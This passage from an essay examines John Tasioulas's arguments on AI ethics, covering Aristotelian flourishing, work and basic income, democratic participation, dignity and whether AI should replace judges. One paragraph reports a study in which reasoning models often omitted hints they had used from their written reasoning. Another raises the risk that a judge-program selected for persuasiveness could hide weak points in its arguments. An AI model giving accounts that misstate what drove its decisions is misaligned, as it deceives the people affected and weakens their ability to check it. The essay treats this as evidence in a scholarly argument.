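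Defenders of a human rights framework for AI can reply that a framework for governance doesn't have to be a complete ethics, just as the highway code doesn't have to include advice on where to drive. Tasioulas has to accept much of this reply, since he also says that human rights law is no blueprint for utopia. His objection succeeds against anyone who wants human rights to settle every question about AI, but many defenders want them only to set limits that companies and states must not cross.

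Besides setting limits on AI, governments decide which research to fund, whether to buy robots for care homes and what to do for people whose jobs disappear. Two policies can respect everyone's rights and still differ greatly in how good they are, so a government needs values other than rights to choose between them.

### The Aristotle white paper

Tasioulas and Josiah Ober, a Stanford scholar of ancient and modern political thought, try to supply those values in *AI Ethics with Aristotle* (Ober and Tasioulas 2024). They start from Aristotle's view of humans as rational, social animals who communicate through language. Living well consists largely in using these capacities with others, and a political community exists to make such a life possible for every member. AI systems should therefore be "intelligent tools" that help people use their capacities, and should not systematically replace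 people in work, friendship, art or politics. They reject Aristotle's views on women and slavery.

They think three narrower goals dominate decisions about AI: economic growth, satisfied preferences and compliance with legal standards such as human rights law. They argue that growth can't be valuable in itself, because selling addictive drugs can raise it. They object to the focus on preferences for the same reasons Tasioulas gives against Russell. They also argue that rights need a deeper basis in human flourishing and don't cover everything that matters. Following the legal scholar Anu Bradford, they associate China with state control, the United States with markets and the European Union with rights. They accept that this is a simplification, and argue that each power treats one useful element as if it were the whole.

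Most of their advice on regulation is cautious. They advise governments to extend existing laws to AI before inventing new ones, and to leave international bodies only what states can't manage alone. Their boldest legal proposal is a right to a human decision.

Ober and Tasioulas also oppose making safety the overall goal of regulation. They argue that this leads regulators to neglect the question of what AI is good for and to treat disputed value judgments as technical problems. This is a sound criticism of a narrow idea of safety, but it gives much less support to their claim that the risk of AI destroying humanity is "seriously over-hyped". That claim depends partly on expectations about how AI would develop, and AI has advanced very quickly since 2024.

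### Can anything replace work?

Besides earning wages, a nurse achieves something difficult and useful, comes to care about the people she works with, and can see herself as contributing on equal terms with other citizens. Ober and Tasioulas add that work, such as repairing a boiler, teaches people about a world in which things don't always go as they intend. If a machine takes the nurse's job, a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, replaces only her wages.

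They also doubt that automation would pay for such an income, because companies can replace workers without becoming much more productive. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise GDP by only about 1 per cent in total over ten years.

The white paper's figures on jobs don't show how urgent the problem is. An Oxford-based study published in 2017 judged that computers could take over 47 per cent of American jobs within 10 to 20 years. McKinsey estimated in 2018 that machines could fully automate under 5 per cent of occupations, but about 30 per cent of the tasks in 60 per cent of them. Both estimates are old, and AI has become far more capable since. They also cover what machines could do, not how many people would lose their jobs. The Oxford list included school bus drivers, although few parents would put their children on a bus with no adult. An employer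 whose software can do part of a job may dismiss someone, hire fewer people or give the worker something else to do.

Some writers expect other activities to take the place of work. John Maynard Keynes hoped in 1930 that people would learn to enjoy leisure, and the philosopher John Danaher has suggested that games could provide the achievements that work provides now. Ober and Tasioulas reply that people play mainly for fun, and that an achievement depends partly on the worth of its goal. Golf can't replace nursing as a source of achievement, because getting a ball into a hole is worth little in itself.

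They are right about golf, but other activities are harder to dismiss. Someone who no longer has to work in a call centre might raise children, look after a sick father or restore a wood, and all of these have worthwhile goals. Tasioulas calls a basic income the passive receipt of a benefit, but people receiving it could be very active. His 2022 essay allows for this by making the objection depend on whether art, friendship, play or religion could soon replace work for most people, but he doesn't show that they couldn't.

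A harder problem arises if machines also become better than people at caring for the sick and restoring woods. Unpaid work would then lose some of its point too, since nobody would need a human to do it. A basic income wouldn't solve this. Protecting jobs wouldn't either, because a job that an employer keeps open only to make the worker feel useful is more like a pastime than like work that other people need.

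The proposal to give workers more say is easier to defend. Ober and Tasioulas point to Germany, where workers have a voice in how companies are run, and want employees to help decide how their workplace uses AI. Giving employees this say would be worthwhile whether AI eliminates many jobs or few.

### Taking part in government

Tasioulas counts participation in self-government as an essential part of civic dignity, the standing of a free and equal citizen. Democracy may produce better decisions by drawing on what different people know. But he also thinks experts who governed well without consulting anyone would treat adults like children. Ober and Tasioulas say that people who do no more than vote every few years aren't truly citizens.

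Their model is ancient Athens, without its slavery and its exclusion of women. A council of 500, chosen by lottery to serve for a year, set the agenda for an assembly that 6,000 to 8,000 citizens attended. AI might make something similar possible in a large country. It could select a random sample of the people a decision affects, explain the issue to each person in suitable language, and circulate proposals before a wider vote.

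The proposal also draws on the work of the political theorist Hélène Landemore, Tasioulas's partner in the humanistic ethics project. In *Open Democracy* (2020), she defends a larger role for randomly chosen citizens. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Landemore, Tasioulas and the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt called the summit's declaration a good start, but argued that ordinary people as well as elites needed a say.

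A system that briefs every citizen could also mislead them all. Ober and Tasioulas acknowledge that an elite might capture it, and they want responsible humans to monitor it, but somebody has to choose the monitors. Many people may also not want the extra work of participating. Tasioulas cites a 2021 poll in which 51 per cent of Europeans favoured replacing at least some members of parliament with AI. He takes this as a sign of disillusionment with democracy. It may be, but some respondents may care more about good decisions than about helping to make them.

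### People who reject the Aristotelian view

Rawls and other liberals think the state should be neutral between views of the good life. A government that follows Aristotle is not neutral, because it prefers active lives to passive ones. Ober and Tasioulas answer that their view still requires freedom, because nobody becomes virtuous by being forced. They add that very different lives can be good, such as those of a care worker and a research scientist. They place themselves in a liberal tradition that includes John Stuart Mill and Joseph Raz and treats freedom as part of living well.

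This protects dissenters from coercion but not from disadvantage. A man might want to live quietly on a basic income and watch films. A government could refuse him the payment and spend the money on creating fulfilling jobs, without ever forcing him to take one. He could fairly complain that officials had used his taxes to promote a life he rejects. Ober and Tasioulas could correctly answer that maximising growth also favours some lives over others. But a government could give him less to complain about by paying a basic income and improving work for those who want it, which is compatible with their view.

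### Where dignity comes from

In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, the narrator, a robot companion, comes to think that people are special because others love them. Tasioulas objects that other people's love can't give someone value unless those people already have value, and that this view would leave the unloved without dignity. God's love might reach everyone equally, but then dignity would depend on disputed claims about God. He hopes for an explanation of dignity that doesn't rely on the supernatural, and he gives human rational capacities a prominent part in it.

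But newborn babies and people with advanced dementia can't step back and weigh reasons. In 2019 Tasioulas included them by attributing dignity to all human beings as members of the species. That gives the right result but doesn't explain why species membership matters. If it matters because members normally develop reason, a kind of machine that normally developed reason would seem to qualify for a similar status. If it matters in its own right, no machine could have human dignity, however well it reasoned.

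A machine might have a dignity of its own. Tasioulas allows that animals may have their own dignity, thinks they have rights, and criticises valuing them only for their use to people. Ober and Tasioulas think a machine that matched the full range of human abilities would very likely have moral status and perhaps rights. They oppose trying to build one because using it as a tool would repeat Aristotle's mistake about slavery.

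Aristotle claimed that some people were slaves by nature, able to follow reasoning but not to deliberate for themselves. He admitted that observers couldn't tell these people from anyone else. Ober and Tasioulas think he believed in them anyway because his ideal city needed their labour. A company that profits from a machine's labour has a similar motive to decide that the machine is only a tool. In 2024 they thought that AI systems lacked real understanding and couldn't question their own goals, but they didn't rule out that this might change in later systems. Their case for treating AI as a tool depends on that description, and they offer no test for when it stops being true.

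## Which decisions should be left to humans

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks into questions. He thought of it mainly as a parody, but his secretary asked for privacy so that she could confide in it. Articles in medical journals proposed that clinics use improved versions to treat hundreds of patients at once. In 1976 Weizenbaum argued that people should stop trying to predict what computers would be able to do and ask whether there are tasks computers shouldn't be given, however well they perform them.

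In his Windsor lecture, Tasioulas asks the narrower question of whether people have a human right to have other humans make certain decisions about them. Someone who lets ChatGPT run their love life may be making a mistake, but isn't necessarily violating anyone's rights. Tasioulas suggests three duties such a right might impose. If a computer is about to decide a woman's claim for unemployment benefit, the benefits office might have to let her opt out and have an official decide. It might have to let her appeal to an official afterwards. Or it might have to keep the computer out of the decision altogether, whatever she wants.

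The ban is the hardest to justify. A claimant who knows that the local official dislikes immigrants may prefer the computer, and a ban would take away that choice to protect her dignity. Tasioulas mentions a possible reason for overriding her: people may have a right to live in a society where humans make enough of the important decisions. Individual opt-outs can't guarantee such a society, because it depends on what everyone else chooses.

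Tasioulas suggests that the right to a human decision could cover killing, imprisonment, hiring, firing and university admission, though he claims no special authority to say which decisions it covers. Controlling traffic lights is probably too trivial. The case for a human decision-maker is stronger when a decision seriously affects someone and reasonable people could weigh the values involved differently.

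### What the law requires

The legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, traces the idea of such a right to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from basing judgments of someone's conduct on automatic profiling. The main version today is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in effect since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorise. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for a human to intervene.

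Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that this right has neither ensured accurate decisions nor protected dignity, and that the law needs other ways to support human agency. The European Commission wants to loosen the right. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, objects that the Commission's plan moves away from a general ban on fully automated decisions. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early draft from the member states dropped the change. The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, so Article 22 could change.

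The EU AI Act of 2024 instead classes AI that helps judges interpret facts and law as high-risk and requires human oversight of it. Its preamble adds that a human must still make the final decision. In June 2026 the Council gave final approval to simplifying some of the Act's rules, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported.

The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights said that people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human "where appropriate". Tasioulas took this in 2023 as a sign that America and Europe were converging. But the Blueprint was never binding, and it disappeared from the White House website when the administration changed in January 2025.

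### The case for AI judges

Tasioulas uses judges as his test case. Many people never get to see one. He cites an OECD estimate that only 46 per cent of the world's population lives under the protection of the law, and a backlog of 30 million cases in India. Richard Susskind, an expert on law and technology, argues that AI could make justice far cheaper and faster. Susskind thinks it is a fallacy to assume that machines must copy human reasoning to do human work.

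Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein argue for algorithms on grounds of consistency. They use "noise" to mean unwanted variation in judgments, as opposed to bias, which pushes judgments in one direction. A judge may be harsher after his football team loses, or harsher than his colleagues all year round. In the American asylum system, one judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent, although the system allocated cases at random. Sunstein points out that an algorithm will treat identical cases identically as long as its code stays the same. He and his co-authors mostly recommend algorithms as aids to human judges, partly because they expect people to resist replacing the judges.

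Tasioulas replies that the law may allow several sentences, none of them better than the others, so variation isn't always a mistake. This is plausible for sentencing but doesn't explain the asylum figures, since randomly allocated caseloads should contain similar proportions of people who qualify.

A better reply, which Sunstein accepts, is that a consistent system can be consistently wrong. A faulty program can harm more people than a harsh judge can, because its use isn't limited to one courtroom. *AI, the Rule of Law, and Algorithmic Rule by Law* (Smuha, 2026) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which careless use of algorithms spread the injustice of an already rigid policy. Sunstein's guarantee also fits fixed formulas better than language models, which can answer the same question differently each time unless their operators remove the randomness.

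Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, proposes a test for deciding when a program is good enough. A panel of perhaps ten experts would compare its opinions with those of ten average judges, without knowing which were which. The program would pass if its opinions persuaded the panel at least as well as the average judge's. Volokh doesn't mind if the program works by generating millions of opinions and screening them against precedent. He asks how people could call a judge bad at judging if it keeps persuading them that its decisions are correct.

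One answer is that a program selected for persuasiveness might become good at hiding the weak points in an argument. Volokh accepts that evaluators have biases and blind spots, but notes that the people who choose human judges have them too.

It is no longer safe to assume, as Tasioulas could in 2023, that no AI system is anywhere near passing such a test. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the language model GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, whereas sympathy did influence the judges. One simulated appeal can't show that a model is fit to judge, but GPT-4o followed the law more closely than the judges did in this one, and much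 stronger models now exist.

Tasioulas objects that Sunstein, in arguing for the use of algorithms in bail decisions, considers only the risk that a defendant will reoffend or abscond. A judge must also consider how serious the charge is, how strong the evidence is and what detention would do to the defendant's dependants, so the objection doesn't depend on how capable the models are. The predictions could still bring a large benefit. Huq cites a study of domestic violence cases which estimated that machine predictions could cut the proportion of released defendants who reoffended from 20 to 10 per cent. A court could avoid Sunstein's mistake by giving the judge the prediction and leaving the rest to her, though she might then defer to it.

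### Why the process matters

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023), Tasioulas chose a test that favours AI judges. He set aside justice, mercy and democracy and asked only whether such judges would serve the rule of law in a thin sense, which even unjust laws can satisfy. He took this sense from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller. It requires laws to be general, public, clear, consistent, fairly stable and possible to obey. They must not apply retroactively, and officials must follow them.

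AI looks most promising on the demand that officials follow the law, since a program doesn't get tired or take bribes. Tasioulas responds that the point of such demands is mainly to respect rational autonomy. A woman who wants to open a café can read the licensing rules, decide whether the business is worth the trouble and plan accordingly. If officials ignore the rules, they frustrate a choice she reasoned her way to. He thinks full respect for her reasoning also requires officials to reach their decision because of the rules, not just to reach one that happens to match them.

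Tasioulas borrows a comparison between two doctors from Plato's *Laws*. One prescribes by trial and error and explains nothing. The other investigates the illness, talks it through with the patient and treats him only with his consent. Even if both cure the patient, only the second lets him take part in the cure. Tasioulas thinks replacing human judges with AI would similarly undermine explainability, answerability and reciprocity.

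### Four questions about an explanation

If an AI system refuses the café owner a licence, Tasioulas would ask whether an explanation exists, whether she can understand it, whether it justifies the refusal, and whether it describes what actually caused the refusal.

Even a neural network's designers often can't tell why it gave a particular answer, so there may be no explanation to give the person affected. If there is one, it may be too technical for her, and even one she understands may be of the wrong kind. In a well-known example, an image classifier told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. (The researchers had chosen the training pictures to produce this fault, to see whether people would notice it.) Lex Machina reportedly predicts American patent cases more accurately than patent lawyers do. It uses data on over 100,000 past cases, including the names of the judges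 and law firms. If a firm usually loses before a certain judge, that may help to predict a ruling, but it isn't a legal reason to rule against the firm's client.

These three problems depend heavily on the technology. Tasioulas had in mind systems that classify cases by statistical patterns. Today's language models can write an opinion in plain English that cites the relevant law, and the café owner could read and challenge that opinion.

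There is still the question of what causes an AI's judgment. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that even an accurate AI judgment would be the product of correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. There is also experimental evidence that models' written reasoning can leave out what influenced them. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic slipped hints into multiple-choice questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 only 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and answering multiple-choice questions is different from deciding a lawsuit, but a court still shouldn't assume that a well-argued opinion reveals what produced the decision.

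Volokh replies that human judges often don't know why they reached a decision either. He asks only that an AI judge give good reasons supporting its decision, but Tasioulas compares such reasons to fool's gold. Whether those reasons actually produced the decision matters most in close cases, where there are sound reasons on both sides and something irrelevant, such as the applicant's surname, might have decided the outcome. Machines have an advantage here that Tasioulas doesn't consider, because testers can run the same case a thousand times with different surnames, which nobody can do with a human judge.

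### Answerability, reciprocity and mercy

An old-fashioned program that applied written rules step by step might give satisfactory answers to all four questions. Tasioulas thinks it would still lack a human judge's ability to commit herself to the law and to a particular decision, take responsibility for that decision and answer for it to the person affected. The engineers and officials behind an AI judge are responsible for the system, but none of them decided that person's case.

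Tasioulas finds support in the psychologist Mandeep Dhami's report that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even though they knew a human might make more errors. Dhami would prefer the algorithm. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2023), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that people rated proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than those before a human. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave decisions that were easier to interpret. The gap seemed to come more from doubts about accuracy and thoroughness than from a feeling that the machine couldn't understand the litigant. So the preference for humans may fade as people come to trust the machines, which makes it weak evidence that answerability has value in itself. But answerability could still be valuable even if people stopped missing it.

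Tasioulas uses "reciprocity" to mean that judge and citizen both use their reason to guide their actions by the same law. In the lecture he calls a broader version of this idea "solidarity" and connects it with mercy. Lord Sales (2021), in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law*, says people may feel subject to "an infernal machine" that does not respond to pleas for mercy. Engineers could program a machine to give lighter sentences to offenders who repent or who suffered abuse as children. Tasioulas thinks the same sentence would mean something different coming from a machine, because a machine can't look at the offender and think that it might have ended up in the dock itself.

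Huq objects that mercy is a poor basis for a right because, as Tasioulas also holds, nobody is entitled to mercy. But a right to ask for mercy from someone capable of feeling it is different from a right to receive it. A prisoner, for example, can have a right to petition for a pardon that the government is free to refuse.

More accurate or more articulate machines would not provide answerability or reciprocity, so this part of the argument has held up better. Tasioulas assumes that machines can't make commitments, and he extends this assumption to general AI that is intelligent only in Russell's means-end sense. If a machine could question its goals and commit itself to the law, he would need a new argument about answerability. His point about mercy might still hold, because it rests on sharing a human life.

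Tasioulas concludes that the three values count against replacing judges with AI but don't show that AI should never replace them. Better decisions or lower costs may outweigh these values, and he expects the answer to vary with the area of law, the stakes and the resources available.

### When a human only signs

Justice Kristina Stern of the New South Wales Court of Appeal is largely sympathetic to Tasioulas in *Commentary on John Tasioulas, The Rule of Algorithm*, but she warns that tools described as merely supportive can shape outcomes while courts still say that humans decide. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court uses a system called VICTOR to help filter appeals. A Chinese platform drafts judgments for judges to review and sign, and had reportedly handled over 15,000 cases by April 2025.

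Nevada planned something similar for disputed unemployment benefits. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), a tool would recommend a ruling from the hearing transcript and evidence, and a human referee would sign or revise it. The aim was to cut the process from three hours to five minutes. A referee can hardly check a transcript in five minutes, so someone would be formally answerable to the claimant even though no person had really judged her case. A right to a human decision would therefore have to specify how much of the work the human does.

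Stern also points out that juries give no reasons, yet the public accepts them. She suggests that the real problem with automated decisions may be the absence of a human and moral framework. The jury example is a serious difficulty for Tasioulas's claims about explanation, and arguably for those about answerability, since jurors don't have to defend a verdict to the defendant. He can still argue that juries widen reciprocity by letting ordinary citizens judge one another. But his case would then depend mostly on reciprocity, which is the hardest of the three values to define or measure.

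### Whether human review makes things worse

Huq accepts that machines shouldn't make decisions with an ethical component, which leaves many trials to humans. He disagrees with Tasioulas mainly about decisions that officials make in large numbers, such as those on welfare. Even on bail, Huq's limit would leave the final decision to a judge if Tasioulas is right that it involves more than prediction.

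He also denies that dignity always favours human decision-makers. A welfare claimant may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger examine her failings, and may prefer a machine that can't look down on her. This is a good argument against banning automated decisions, but not against letting people opt out of them, since she could still choose the machine.

Huq mainly worries that human review adds errors. He cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk assessment made the predictions less accurate overall. After the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom in 2005 to depart from sentencing guidelines, differences between judges' sentences nearly doubled in some places.

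He applies the same reasoning to appeals. Suppose a program wrongly refuses benefits to 50 people, and 40 of them appeal along with 160 people whom it rightly refused. If the reviewers correct 30 of the mistakes but wrongly approve 32 of the other claims, total errors rise from 50 to 52, but 30 people now receive money they were entitled to. Whether the appeals were worthwhile depends on how bad it is to refuse an eligible person compared with paying an ineligible one, which the number of errors doesn't measure. The answer would also be different for bail, where wrongly releasing somebody may lead to a violent crime.

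Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one based on sound data and compatible with privacy, equality and due process. People could reasonably want both rights, because good calibration protects everyone who goes through the system, while an appeal to a human helps a person whose case the designers didn't foresee.

### Real judges and people without one

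Critics may say that Tasioulas compares real machines with ideal judges. Many judges are rushed, and some invent their reasons afterwards. Stern adds that AI might look better where governments put pressure on the courts, though governments could also influence the software. Tasioulas replies that people can at least hope for a human judge who explains, answers and shows solidarity, whereas such hope is out of place with a machine. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, also resist the argument from human flaws, because they think decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

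The reply about hope is a reason to improve bad courts before giving up on them, but it offers little to someone whose case is one of the 30 million pending in India. If her landlord is keeping her deposit, a reliable machine that rules this week may do more for her rational autonomy than a human judge who rules in ten years, because she can plan her life around the result.

For a small claim, letting a machine decide, with a right of appeal to a human, seems better than banning machine decisions. But the appeal has to be affordable and reasonably quick, or only rich litigants will get a human decision. The argument for letting a machine decide is much weaker for a prison sentence, because the state is choosing to inflict serious harm and can be expected to pay for a judge who is accountable for the decision.
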